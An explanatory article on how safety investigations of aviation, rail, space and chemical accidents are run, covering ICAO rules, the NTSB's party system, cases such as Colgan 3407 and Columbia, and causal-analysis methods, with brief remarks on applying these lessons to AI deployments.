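# Lessons from accident investigation for assessing the risks of complex technology and AI

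## What a safety investigation is

A safety investigation is an inquiry into an accident whose only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Investigators collect evidence, work out what happened and why, publish a report and recommend changes. They do not punish anyone or award damages. The best-known rules for this work come from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flying, first adopted them in 1951 as Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international aviation. Investigators of railway, marine and pipeline accidents work in much the same way. Some researchers and policymakers now want to apply the method to artificial intelligence, and a few propose an AI investigation board.

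### Six terms and a pan of oil

When somebody fries chips at home, the hot oil is a hazard, which is a thing or condition that can cause harm. A barrier is anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. Here the barriers are the fryer's thermostat, the smoke alarm, the lid within reach, and the household rule that nobody leaves the room while the fryer is on. Every barrier has failure modes, which are the ways it can fail. The thermostat can stick, the alarm's battery can run flat, and the cook can forget the rule when the phone rings. People and organisations have failure modes, just as components do.

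An incident is an unintended event that harmed safety or could have. For example, a cook leaves oil on the heat to answer the phone, comes back to find it smoking, and switches off the heat. If the oil has already caught fire but the cook covers it with a lid in time, leaving at most a scorch mark, the incident is also a near miss, because it could have become an accident but did no serious harm. An accident is an unintended event that causes serious harm or damage, such as the fire destroying the kitchen because no lid was at hand.

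The near miss and the accident began the same way, and the position of a lid determined which one happened. "Serious incident" is the formal aviation term for an incident with a high probability of an accident. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the current edition of Annex 13, includes a note that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result, which is the reason to investigate events in which nobody got hurt.

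Legal definitions are narrower and differ from one another. For a crewed aircraft, ICAO counts an event as an accident only if it happens between the first person's boarding for a flight and the last person's getting off. The event must also involve a death or serious injury, structural damage that would normally need major repair, or an aircraft that is missing or completely inaccessible. Serious injuries include those that require more than 48 hours in hospital, but not simple finger fractures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air, sea, road, rail and pipeline accidents, uses the word much more broadly. Under its procedural rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), "accident" includes incidents, derailments, ruptures and other mishaps. Under Britain's *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003*, ministers may even class an omission as an incident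 if it did no damage but might have done in other circumstances. Accident counts from two bodies are therefore comparable only if both counted the same kinds of event.

### How it differs from a trial, an enforcement case, an audit and an internal review

Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. ICAO added this objective in 1976. It introduced a provision on separating investigations from judicial and administrative proceedings in 1994 and strengthened it in 2010, but did not require each state to set up an independent investigation authority until 2016. Because the aim is prevention, the authority sets the extent of each investigation by the safety lessons it expects to draw, so a harmless event with an unfamiliar cause can deserve more effort than a fatal one with a familiar cause.

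A single derailment or crash may lead to several inquiries at once, and they are easy to confuse. An audit differs from the others because it can begin without an accident.

| Inquiry | Who runs it | What it may compel | What it may conclude | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | An independent investigation body | Answers, records, access to sites and wreckage | Causes and contributing factors, with recommendations | Anyone, to improve safety; the law limits its use in court |
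| Criminal trial | A court, on a prosecutor's case | Witnesses and documents, though defendants can usually stay silent | Guilty or not guilty | The state, to punish; often civil claimants as well |
| Regulator's enforcement case | The agency that enforces the rules | Records and inspections, within its legal powers | Whether somebody broke a rule | The regulator, to fine, restrict or prosecute |
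| Audit | An auditor from inside or outside the organisation | Whatever a contract or law opens to the auditor | Whether practice meets a standard | The client, and any regulator or customer who asked for the audit |
| Company's internal review | The company | What an employer can require of its own staff | Whatever the managers asked about, discipline included | The managers, and outsiders if the company shares it or the law obliges it to |

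Safety investigators have strong powers. A British rail inspector can enter railway property and the land next to it, including private houses, and require people to answer questions and hand over records. Under the *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003*, refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence punishable by up to 51 weeks in prison. The American board can subpoena testimony, medical records and personal electronic devices, and it alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence.

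These powers would achieve little without some protection for the people who answer. A driver who has to explain a missed signal will say as little as possible if he expects the explanation to be read out in court. ICAO therefore requires states to keep certain records for safety investigations alone, including witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, medical details and the investigators' own opinions. Otherwise, it says, people will stop speaking openly to investigators. The protection is strong but not guaranteed, because an authority designated by the state may release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this and future investigations.

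The U.S. Code also protects the board's conclusions by barring the use of any part of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Lawyers still argue over how far the ban extends. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, in which a federal court excluded a board report and parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. One side had argued that factual information from an investigation is admissible, whether or not the board's findings are.

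Investigators cannot stop readers from drawing their own conclusions about fault. Under the British Act, inspectors must not consider blame, but they may report a cause even where readers are likely to infer blame from it. "No blame" limits only what investigators decide, so a report can still be painful for the people in it.

In practice the inquiries overlap. The American board has priority over other federal agencies unless they suspect a crime. If the event turns out to be criminal, the FBI or local police take the lead. Manufacturers and airlines often join the board's fact-finding as "parties", which are outside organisations with useful technical knowledge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a party that reviews its own procedures after the accident must give the findings to the investigator-in-charge, the senior investigator who directs the inquiry. Britain's chief rail inspector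 can go further by ordering railway companies to investigate certain kinds of accident themselves and specifying how.

### Why investigators are separate from regulators

For much of the twentieth century the US government saw no need for the separation. According to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress first gave the job of investigating air accidents to the Department of Commerce, in 1926. In 1967 it created the board as a nominally independent agency inside the new Department of Transportation. The department also regulated transport and ran parts of it, so an honest inquiry into a crash might find fault with the department's own rules or inspections. Congress concluded in 1974 that no agency could do the work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other, and the board left the department on 1 April 1975.

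Britain reached a similar arrangement after two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington station in London, in October 1999, killing 31 people. At the time, the Health and Safety Executive both regulated railway safety and investigated railway accidents. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended transferring the investigations to a new investigation branch, The Irish Times reported in *New rail bodies needed to put safety back on track*.

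Conflict of interest was one argument for a separate rail accident investigator, and the effect of criminal investigations on people's willingness to talk was another. Police and the regulator's inspectors used to seal off a crash site while they determined whether anyone had committed a crime. According to The Independent, witnesses told the inquiry that this encouraged people to "clam up" and turn to lawyers. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch began work in October 2005 with no power to prosecute.

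The American board is outside every government department, whereas the British branch is by law part of a minister's department. The British arrangement still separates the branch from the regulator and the prosecutor, which is the separation Cullen's witnesses cared about. It is harder to say whether the branch would remain independent after an accident that embarrassed the minister.

Governments can still hinder safety investigations. In March 2026 ICAO amended Annex 13 because some states had halted investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, so safety reports came late or never. Recent accidents involving suspected "unlawful interference", aviation's term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage, had raised the concern. Under the new guidance, a state with a conflict of interest may, but need not, hand the inquiry to another state or invite outside observers. The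 changes apply from November 2028.

### Boards recommend and do not regulate

Investigators don't make rules for the same reason. A board that wrote safety rules would eventually have to investigate an accident that its own rules had allowed. Boards instead issue safety recommendations to whoever can act on them, such as a regulator, a manufacturer, a local government or an airline. The recipient may decline. Under Annex 13, a state that receives a recommendation from another state must reply within ninety days with the action it has taken or is considering, or its reasons for taking none. On British railways, recommendations can go to the regulator, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). ORR's *How we investigate incidents* explains that the regulator considers them and, where appropriate, passes them to the companies responsible, which must take them into account and act where necessary.

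Recipients carry out most safety recommendations, even though they are not binding. By August 2024 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700 of them. It says recipients carried out 82 percent of the closed ones. That figure leaves out about 2,800 recommendations that were still open, and it measures adoption rather than the number of accidents prevented, which is much harder to measure.

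### From notification to follow-up

Investigations differ enormously in size, but most go through the same stages. The time limits here are ICAO's.

1. Notification: the state where the accident happened alerts the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, without waiting for complete details.
2. The decision to investigate, and the choice of an investigator-in-charge.
3. Fact-gathering: investigators visit the scene, secure the wreckage, read out the recorders, interview witnesses and go through maintenance records. If the accident has drawn heightened public attention, they should publish the established facts within thirty days.
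4. Analysis, in which they reconstruct the sequence of events and settle on causes. In the United States this ends in a formal statement of probable cause.
5. Consultation: the other states involved get thirty days to comment on a draft, or sixty if they ask. The investigating state must work their comments into the report or, if they prefer, print them at the back.
6. The final report, within twelve months if possible. If it is late, the investigators owe the public a progress statement on every anniversary of the accident.
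7. Follow-up, in which the board records the replies to its recommendations and the recipients track their own progress.

The steps of an investigation do not follow a strict order. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives the example of investigators returning to the manufacturer with new questions after analyzing engine data. The board generally aims to finish in 12 to 24 months. Investigators issue urgent recommendations without waiting for the final report, and the investigating state must reopen a closed case if significant new evidence emerges.

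### Complex systems and AI deployments

An investigation this elaborate suits complex systems, but is unnecessary for something like a chip pan, whose failure modes fit on a sheet of paper. A technological system is complex when its parts, including people and organisations, affect one another so much that nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole by examining the parts one at a time. An airline flight is complex in this sense because a shortcut in a maintenance hangar, a confusing display and a late change of runway may each be harmless alone but lethal together. Having many parts is not enough to make something complex, since a brick wall has thousands. The parts of a complex system also keep changing, as staff leave and software is updated. Investigators therefore look well beyond the wreckage. Under ICAO's rules, they can ask the states concerned about any organisation whose activities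 may have influenced the flight, even indirectly.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks in many steps. An AI deployment is a model in use, together with its tools, permissions, users, operators and safeguards. For example, an airline might use a model to draft replies to customers who want refunds. If the airline connects the model to its booking and payment systems so that it can look up tickets and send money, it has an agent. The deployment also includes the cap on each refund, the clerk who checks large refunds and the customers who try to trick the system. If money goes to the wrong people, the fault may lie in the model, a cap that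 was set too high or a clerk's workload that was too heavy for careful checks.

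## How investigation teams are organised

No one person knows enough about engines, weather, fatigue and air traffic control to explain an airline crash, so investigators of large accidents work in teams. The best-known arrangement is that of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to its *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002), written by staff for colleagues who run investigations, a major air accident can involve more than 100 technical specialists and as many as a dozen parties. The NTSB's own team covers about thirteen specialties, so most of the people involved work for other organisations. The manual is old and was never binding, but the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), written for companies involved in an investigation, describes the same structure.

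### From the duty roster to the vote

The crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 is a good example because the NTSB slides *Aviation Engineering Investigator Roles* give a date for nearly every step of the investigation. The aircraft, a twin-engine turboprop bound for Buffalo, New York, stalled and crashed into a house on the night of 12 February 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

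The NTSB draws up a new duty roster each week. Anyone on it must be reachable at all hours and able to get to the airport within about two hours of a call. Most don't keep a suitcase packed, the board explains, because the next accident may be in Florida or Alaska. When news of an accident comes in, senior managers decide whether to send a go-team, the group of investigators on call, and which specialists to include. A runway collision may need only specialists in flight operations and air traffic control, and perhaps one in human performance. First reports are often wrong, so if the managers can't tell whether they need a metallurgist, they send one anyway, and the investigator-in-charge sends home anyone who isn't needed. Meanwhile, an investigator from the nearest regional office hurries to the scene and secures it.

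The team investigating the Colgan crash left Washington on 13 February in a government jet that had to make two trips. On the first trip it carried a board member, the investigator-in-charge, the structures specialist and someone to help the families. A gas leak was still feeding the fire when they walked round the wreckage. The jet took the flight recorders back to Washington, where the recorder groups work.

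The board member who travels with the team is its public spokesperson. At an organisational meeting that first evening, the investigator-in-charge tells any reporters and lawyers to leave, names the parties and forms the groups. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, takes part by law, but the board can refuse anyone else. The parties to the Colgan investigation were the FAA, the airline, and three unions representing the pilots, the flight attendants and the controllers. Bombardier had built the aircraft in Canada, so under ICAO's rules its engineers came as advisers to the Canadian investigators rather than as a party. The investigation had twelve groups, including one on pipelines, presumably because of the gas.

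An NTSB specialist chairs each group, and the parties supply members who know the subject. These members must be the parties' employees, not hired consultants. During the work they answer to the group's chair rather than their employer, at least formally.

The groups begin with evidence that won't last, because gauge readings fade, rescuers knock switches and bare metal corrodes. The Colgan team spent eight days at the scene, and every evening the groups met to report what they had found and what they would do next. At these meetings, each chair gets five to ten minutes and may give only facts. The investigator-in-charge allows no questions about what the facts mean and no talk of causes. This rule makes it less likely that one group will spend the next day looking for a broken part that another group has already blamed.

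Before anyone goes home, each group completes one official set of field notes, which every member signs. Members who disagree with the notes must write down where and why, or they are counted as agreeing.

The next stage takes months. Investigators take apart engines and instruments, run simulations and interview the people who trained the crew. In May 2009 the board also questioned 20 witnesses at a three-day public hearing. Each chair turns the field notes into a factual report and shows a draft to the group. The chair doesn't have to accept the members' comments, but a party that still objects can write a letter, which goes into the public file on the accident.

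The chair also writes a second report on what the facts mean, which the parties never see. The main safeguard in this design is that outsiders help establish what happened, but only the board's staff do the analysis.

Dividing the work by specialty has a drawback, since accidents tend to involve several specialties at once. On the Colgan flight, the captain had set a switch for icy conditions, which made the stall warning come on at a higher speed. The first officer had looked up landing speeds for conditions without ice, so the crew was aiming for a landing speed 13 knots below the speed at which the warning would sound. The warning sounded with very little ice on the aircraft, and the captain pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The systems group could document the switch, the operations group the speeds and the weather group the ice, but someone had to put the three together.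 Under the manual, that is the job of the investigator-in-charge, who combines the work of groups pursuing the same line of inquiry and looks for gaps and contradictions between the groups' findings.

The parties examine the facts for the last time in a technical review, which took place on 9 November 2009 in the Colgan case. They can ask for more work. They can also submit their own proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations, which they must copy to the other parties. The time limit for submissions is 30 days in the manual and 60 days in the Colgan slides. Staff circulated their first draft on 17 November, so some of the submissions probably arrived after it was written.

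The draft then goes up through the managers to the five board members, who normally have at least two weeks to read it. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same political party, and at least three must have technical qualifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2007 briefing for Congress, *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. The board votes in public on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. Members can rewrite the staff's draft or send it back, and those who lose a vote can publish a dissent. The Colgan vote took place on 2 February 2010, ten days before the first anniversary of the crash. Anyone with a direct interest can ask the board to reconsider, but needs new evidence or proof that the analysis was faulty.

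### Which specialists go to which accident

The NTSB forms fewer groups for a train crash than for an air crash, but works in the same way. Its published lists show the usual groups for each.

| Group | What it examines | Air | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Fatigue, medication, training, workload, equipment design | Yes | Yes |
| Weather | Conditions over a wide area around the scene | Yes | Yes |
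| Survival factors | Impact forces, injuries, evacuation, rescue | Yes | Yes |
| Operations | The journey, and the crew's duties in the days before it | Yes | Yes |
| Maintenance records | Past inspections and repairs | Yes | Yes |
| Recorders | Data and voice recordings | Yes | If fitted |
| Structures | The airframe, and the angle at which it hit the ground | Yes | No |
| Powerplants | Engines and propellers | Yes | No |
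| Systems | Hydraulics, electrics, instruments, flight controls | Yes | No |
| Air traffic control | Radar tracks and conversations with the crew | Yes | No |
| Aircraft performance | How the aircraft moved, and why | Yes | No |
| Locomotive | The locomotive's condition and handling | No | Yes |
| Track | Rails and the ground under them | No | Yes |
| Signals | What the signals displayed, and whether they worked | No | Yes |

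The board's specialists in human performance, weather and survival factors serve every mode, including road and sea. Sleepiness, fog and blocked exits are much the same in each. Every mode also has an operations group, but someone who understands airline rosters may know little about freight trains. An investigator who has studied a tired pilot can ask a train driver better questions, and a board that covers several modes can keep such a specialist busy. This is a good argument for having one board cover several modes, though nobody seems to have measured how much difference it makes.

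### Three other designs

Other boards have made different choices about how many industries to cover and whom to let in.

| Body | What it covers | Who settles the findings | Where it gets expertise it doesn't employ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board | Air, rail, road, sea and pipelines | Five members, by vote | Parties, other agencies, laboratories |
| Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch | Railways and trams | The chief inspector | Contractors and universities, plus railway staff whom it trains to record evidence |
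| Dutch Safety Board | Transport, industry, health care, defence and more | A small permanent board | Associate board members, advisory committees, hired experts |
| US Chemical Safety Board | Chemical accidents at industrial sites | Up to five members, by vote | Contract laboratories, consultants, other agencies |

The British branch covers only rail, as air and sea have their own branches. It has only a few dozen staff, many of them from the railway industry. Railway companies don't join its teams as parties, but they can comment on a draft report. Because an inspector may be hours away from a derailment, the branch trains and accredits some railway employees to photograph the scene and write down whatever might disappear before the inspectors arrive. This resembles the American arrangement on a smaller scale, with industry employees doing a narrow job under instruction.

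The Dutch, by contrast, have a single board that can investigate almost any sector. In 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede, and a few months later a fire in a crowded café in Volendam killed young people at a New Year's party. The transport board had no authority to investigate either accident, and in 2005 the government replaced it with the current board. The new board can't employ experts in every field, so it brings in associate members and forms an advisory committee of outsiders for a particular inquiry. The advantage is that fewer accidents fall outside the authority of any investigator. In 2021, for example, the board published an investigation into security holes in Citrix software, which a rail or aviation investigator could not have taken up.

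Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in a 1990 law, modelling it on the transportation board, and investigators started work in 1998. The law requires members who know about subjects such as accident reconstruction and safety engineering, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* explains. Companies and unions supply documents and may watch tests, but they are not part of the team.

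The Chemical Safety Board's future is uncertain. The president's budget would end its funding, according to the board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. OPB (2026) counted this as Donald Trump's sixth attempt to do so since 2017, and it came while the board was investigating a chemical disaster at Longview, Washington. Congress had continued to fund the board until then, most recently for the 2026 financial year (King & Spalding, *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, 2026). Only two of the board's five seats were filled when it publicly opposed the government's plan to loosen rules on chemical disasters (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*).

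The board's staff have kept working. In August 2026 they finished a report on a blast that killed two people at a U.S. Steel plant and recommended written procedures for flushing gas valves, according to Associated Press' *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2* (2026). A month later they issued their final report on a furnace explosion at a Shell plastics plant, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026). The American Chemistry Council, the trade association of the companies it investigates, has lobbied to save the board. However well the law protects a board's independence from regulators, the board can do little without a budget.

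### Manufacturers and airlines as parties

The transportation board is the only one of the four that makes companies with a stake in the result full members of its fact-finding groups. It does this partly because the engineers who designed a part such as a rudder know things about it that no government investigator could learn in a few months. The board would need a far larger staff to manage without them. Including companies also allows faster repairs, because a manufacturer whose engineers help take apart a failed component can start fixing the same component on other aircraft before the board starts writing its report.

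Jim Hall, who chaired the board in the late 1990s, gave the Boeing 737 as his example. Boeing found in its own tests that the rudder could jam, told the board and redesigned the rudder for well over $100 million, according to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999).

The objection is that these companies may soon be defendants. In 1999, experts thought that year's EgyptAir crash might cost the companies involved up to $600 million. The companies' employees help collect the facts on which such claims depend, and learn them before the victims' families do. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator who had chaired an operations group, told Salon that party members were preparing for litigation while they served. Asked whether he had encountered deliberate delays, shadings or misleading statements, he said this happened "all the time."

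The worst known case followed the explosion of TWA Flight 800 off New York in 1996, which killed all 230 people on board. Investigators wanted to know whether air-conditioning units under the central fuel tank could have heated it enough to create flammable vapour. Boeing said it had no studies on this, but it had one on the 747. Obtaining it took three years, a freedom-of-information request and the involvement of a senator and the congressional auditors. Boeing blamed a misunderstanding between its civil and military divisions.

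Norman Mineta, a former congressman whose subcommittee had overseen the board, defended the system anyway. He argued that every party has something to hide or lose, so the conflicts of interest act as "equal and opposite forces" and cancel out. An airline that wants to blame the aircraft must convince the company that built it, and the pilots' union will resist anyone who wants to blame the crew.

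This argument has some merit, but rivals can check one another only on evidence they can all see. An airline's engineer can dispute Boeing's account of a broken part he can examine, but he can't ask for a study he doesn't know exists. Hall's own example, the 737's rudder, illustrates both sides. After a United Airlines 737 crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, parts of its rudder mechanism went missing for months before turning up at a United facility, which the board attributed to an honest mistake. Later Boeing and United found another 737 with rudder trouble and tested it before telling the board, which publicly criticised them. On those occasions the two rivals were on the same side. Anyone investigating a product that only its maker understands, including an AI model, will have the same difficulty.

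The balance also depends on who takes part in the investigation. The board doesn't admit victims' families or their representatives. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for some of the TWA families, wanted it to admit experts hired by the families. Cynthia Lebow of the research institute RAND replied that families have no technical knowledge of aircraft and that lawyers would rush to sign up clients. Her first objection doesn't apply to O'Reilly's proposal, since the hired experts would have that knowledge, but her second is harder to answer.

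Lebow was leading a study of the board that Hall had commissioned for $400,000. RAND released it in December 1999 and published it the following year as *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000). It concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances but has inherent conflicts of interest, which could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. The researchers' concern had grown because crashes were costing companies more and lawsuits depended more on the board's findings.

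RAND also found that the agency was poorly equipped to challenge the parties. In May of that year, Lebow had told Congress that staff worked 52 hours a week, against an industry average of 42, and that 40 percent of the most experienced said they were getting no training. This matters for the conflict of interest because a group chair who is overworked and whose knowledge is out of date will find it hard to tell when a manufacturer's engineer is leaving something out.

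Lebow and colleagues wanted to keep the parties in investigations but reduce their influence. They recommended that the board make experts from government laboratories, universities and independent companies full participants in the party process, which until then they had mostly advised from outside. The board should first survey the whole country for available experts and then sign standing agreements with them. They also recommended that the board train its own staff better, plan its staffing, and give a fuller statement of causes than its short formula of probable cause.

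By 2007 the board had done some of this. It had a formal agreement with NASA, worked closely with several military laboratories, and regularly consulted academics. But the outsiders still played a supporting role, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress had not taken up the question.

The same briefing describes a different weakness, which is that parties kept out of the staff's analysis can still lobby the board members who vote on it. After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001, both the airline and Airbus, which had built the aircraft, lobbied the members hard over the wording of the report. Ellen Engleman Conners, then the chair, said so publicly, but maintained that lobbying had never changed a result, only delayed it. The members then split over the staff's draft, and the majority moved the design of the rudder controls ahead of the airline's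 pilot training in the list of causes. They had a respectable reason, because the new order matched the new recommendations. Two members dissented, arguing that the statement of cause should follow the evidence and not the recommendations. Nobody showed that lobbying had swayed the vote.

The board can punish parties that break its rules. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters. In response, the board cut off Boeing's access to its information about the investigation that June, but let the company remain a party.

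Staffing is still tight. Featherston and Sterman, in *Fly By*, a 2024 television investigation, reported that the board had fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. From 2015 to 2023 the board sent nobody to at least a fifth of the fatal ones. That figure includes 2020, when the pandemic kept its investigators away from more than three quarters of that year's fatal events. When the board did not travel, the FAA or others did the work at the scene. The board's Joe Sedor told the reporters that it never delegates the investigation itself. John Goglia, a former board member, thought that investigators who stay away risk missing critical details, and that the FAA's inspectors were no substitute. RAND had worried mainly about major crashes with a lot of money at stake, but the board may depend on others most when a small aircraft crashes. The check that Mineta described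 can then fail altogether, because there may be only one party at the site.

### The Columbia board

NASA chose the people who would investigate the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Sean O'Keefe, the head of NASA, set up the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that day, under a plan the agency had written after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. He asked Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, to chair it. The plan assigned most of the other seats by job title, mainly to safety and accident specialists from the armed forces and the transport agencies.

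Members of Congress doubted that such a board could judge the agency that had appointed it. Under the first charter, it would have relied on NASA for staff and followed NASA's procedures. O'Keefe revised the charter more than once in the following weeks to loosen these ties. Gehman hired staff of his own, and the board published its report itself. He also asked O'Keefe to stop the managers who had run Columbia's flight from supporting the investigation, and NASA eventually removed them from that work.

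Five civilians also joined the board, bringing it to thirteen members: the aeronautical engineer Sheila Widnall, the physicist Douglas Osheroff, the retired industrialist Roger Tetrault, the former astronaut Sally Ride, and John Logsdon, a political scientist who had spent his career on the history of space policy. The board was still not completely independent. NASA put the civilians on its payroll, which allowed the board to meet in private, and some 400 NASA engineers worked for the board alongside its own staff of about 120. In that respect Gehman was in the same position as any investigator-in-charge whose team includes party members.

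The board divided its work among four groups. One looked at management and the handling of materials, one at training and operations, and one at engineering. The fourth studied NASA's history, budget and culture. The transportation board lists no separate group for that subject in air or rail investigations.

The engineers had to find out whether a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing could have destroyed the shuttle. Managers had decided during the flight that the strike was not dangerous, and the head of the shuttle programme still doubted the foam theory several days after the accident. In July engineers fired a similar piece at a wing panel at more than 500 miles an hour, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. Hot gas entering through a hole like that would have melted the wing from the inside.

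A purely technical inquiry could have stopped there and recommended better foam, but it would not have explained how NASA had acted. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which there were pictures, and NASA had gradually come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get military pictures of the wing, and managers let every request drop. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, had written a book about how NASA came to accept worsening damage as normal before Challenger. She testified to the board in April 2003, then joined its staff and worked on a chapter comparing the two accidents. The final report, published that August, gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam. The causes it listed included years of tight budgets, pressure to keep to the schedule, reliance on past success and a structure that kept bad news from reaching the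 people who needed it.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the mixture of disciplines, because the new members brought independence and new kinds of knowledge at the same time. The presidential commission on Challenger had also already criticised NASA's decision-making, and Vaughan's book had been out for seven years. The mixture probably turned the organisation into a subject with its own group, evidence and chapters, when it might have been a few paragraphs at the end of an engineering report. Investigators can examine organisational problems without such a group. The transportation board's staff had none in the Colgan case, and the safety issues they raised still included fatigue, commuting and the FAA's own oversight.

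## How investigators decide what caused an accident

Accident investigators work from recorders, wreckage, documents, interviews, tests and simulations, and none of these is enough alone. Wreckage is damaged by the impact and again when it is recovered from the seabed. Maintenance records show what a mechanic signed for, which may not be what the mechanic did. Witnesses forget, and news coverage can influence what they report. Recorders are more reliable, but like the activity logs of AI systems, they hold only what their designers chose to include.

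### Checking one source against another

On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) combines data from the cockpit voice recorder, the flight data recorder and radar into one timeline. The flight data recorder showed that the autopilot disconnected at 1:49:45 a.m. A warning sounds when this happens unless a pilot disconnects it by hand, and the voice recorder captured none. Investigators concluded that a pilot had disconnected it, which they could not have learned from either recorder alone.

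The order of events mattered, even when they were only a second apart. The throttles moved to idle at 1:49:53. The elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tip the nose up or down, moved one second later, so the pilot cannot have pulled the throttles back in reaction to the dive. Both recorders stopped about forty seconds after that, when the engines were off and the power failed. Investigators used radar data to trace the rest of the flight, as the aircraft climbed back to about 25,000 feet and fell again.

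Two sources support each other only if they are independent. Two witnesses who have compared their stories provide little more evidence than one, and a simulator that runs on the manufacturer's figures cannot confirm those figures.

Interviews are most useful when they are done early. Three days after the crash, investigators questioned the captain and first officer who had flown the same aircraft to Los Angeles the day before the crash. The captain listed an autopilot problem among several minor ones but called the aircraft "almost perfect". The first officer did not mention an autopilot problem, and neither man had written anything about one in the logbook. More than a year after the crash, the captain described trouble with the autopilot.

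Investigators also need to establish custody, meaning who has had a piece of evidence since the accident and what they did to it. They usually photograph and label a part before moving it, lock it up, record everyone who handles it, and let the parties watch when anyone takes it apart. Otherwise they can't tell crash damage from later damage. In February 2000, two rivets failed in the elevator mechanism of an AeroMexico 767. American and Egyptian investigators both wanted to see the parts, but Boeing had not kept them. According to Egypt's comments, appended to the NTSB's report, the investigators had only Boeing's word that nothing had jammed.

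### The counterfactual test

Once investigators know what happened, they count an event as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual test. The US National Transportation Safety Board applied it to American Airlines Flight 587, which lost its tail fin over New York in 2001 after the first officer alternately pushed the left and right rudder pedals hard. According to Claims Journal (2004), the board found that if he had stopped at any time before the fin failed, the aircraft would have straightened itself and the accident would not have happened.

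The test doesn't rank causes. The design of the rudder controls and the airline's pilot training may have passed it too, so it could not settle the board members' dispute over which of the two to list first. It also counts far too many factors as causes, since even cancelling the flight would have prevented the crash. Investigators therefore keep the factors that somebody could reasonably have changed, which is a matter of judgement.

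The test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a lorry fails to stop at the bottom of a hill and crashes. Its brake fluid has leaked away, and a mechanic has also fitted the brake pads wrongly. Either fault alone would have left the lorry without brakes. Fixing only one of them would not have prevented the crash, so the test gives the absurd result that neither fault caused it.

Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe the usual solution, which is to apply the test to an imagined case without the other fault. If the pads had been right, the lorry would have crashed with the leak but not without it, so the leak counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, the pads are a cause too. This solution suits investigators, because an owner who fixes only the leak will crash again. But it works only if they know about both faults. An investigator who finds the leak and stops looking will wrongly conclude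 that the lorry would have been safe without it.

### Why-Because Analysis

An explanation of a crash may contain dozens of causal links, and it is easy to test some and assume the rest. Ladkin and Loer, in *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, describe a method for testing them all, called Why-Because Analysis. The analyst lists every significant event and condition. Höhl and Ladkin explain that the analyst then works backwards from the accident, asking which items on the list caused it, which items caused those, and so on. Each answer has to pass the counterfactual test. The causes of an event, taken together, must also have made it inevitable. The result is a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, which a specialist can check further with a formal proof.

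Ladkin and Loer use the practice example of an aircraft that stalls (its wings stop producing enough lift) and hits the ground. If it stalled at 100 feet, the stall was probably enough to cause the impact. At 6,000 feet a pilot has time to recover, so the stall was not sufficient, and the analyst must add that the pilot did not recover in time. Adding this seems pedantic for the stall at 100 feet, but they would include it there too, because somebody might then study how to recover from a stall that low.

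They found a more serious gap in the official account of a DC-10 that lost an engine while taking off from Chicago in 1979. The American board's statement of probable cause began with bad maintenance, which made the engine tear off. The damage disabled two warning systems and retracted the left wing's slats, the panels on its front edge that help it fly slowly, and the wing stalled. But simulator tests had shown that the aircraft was still controllable with those slats in, as long as it stayed above the left wing's new stalling speed of 159 knots. The statement left out that the pilots slowed down to that speed. They did so because the airline's procedure for an engine failure required it, and because the systems that would have warned them were disabled.

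The board described all this in the body of its report but left it out of the conclusion. Ladkin and Loer think the omission distorted the public debate. McDonnell Douglas, which built the DC-10, published a defence of the aircraft that followed the official statement and so left out what the pilots could have known. The omission probably affected safety less, since the board still recommended fully duplicated warning systems.

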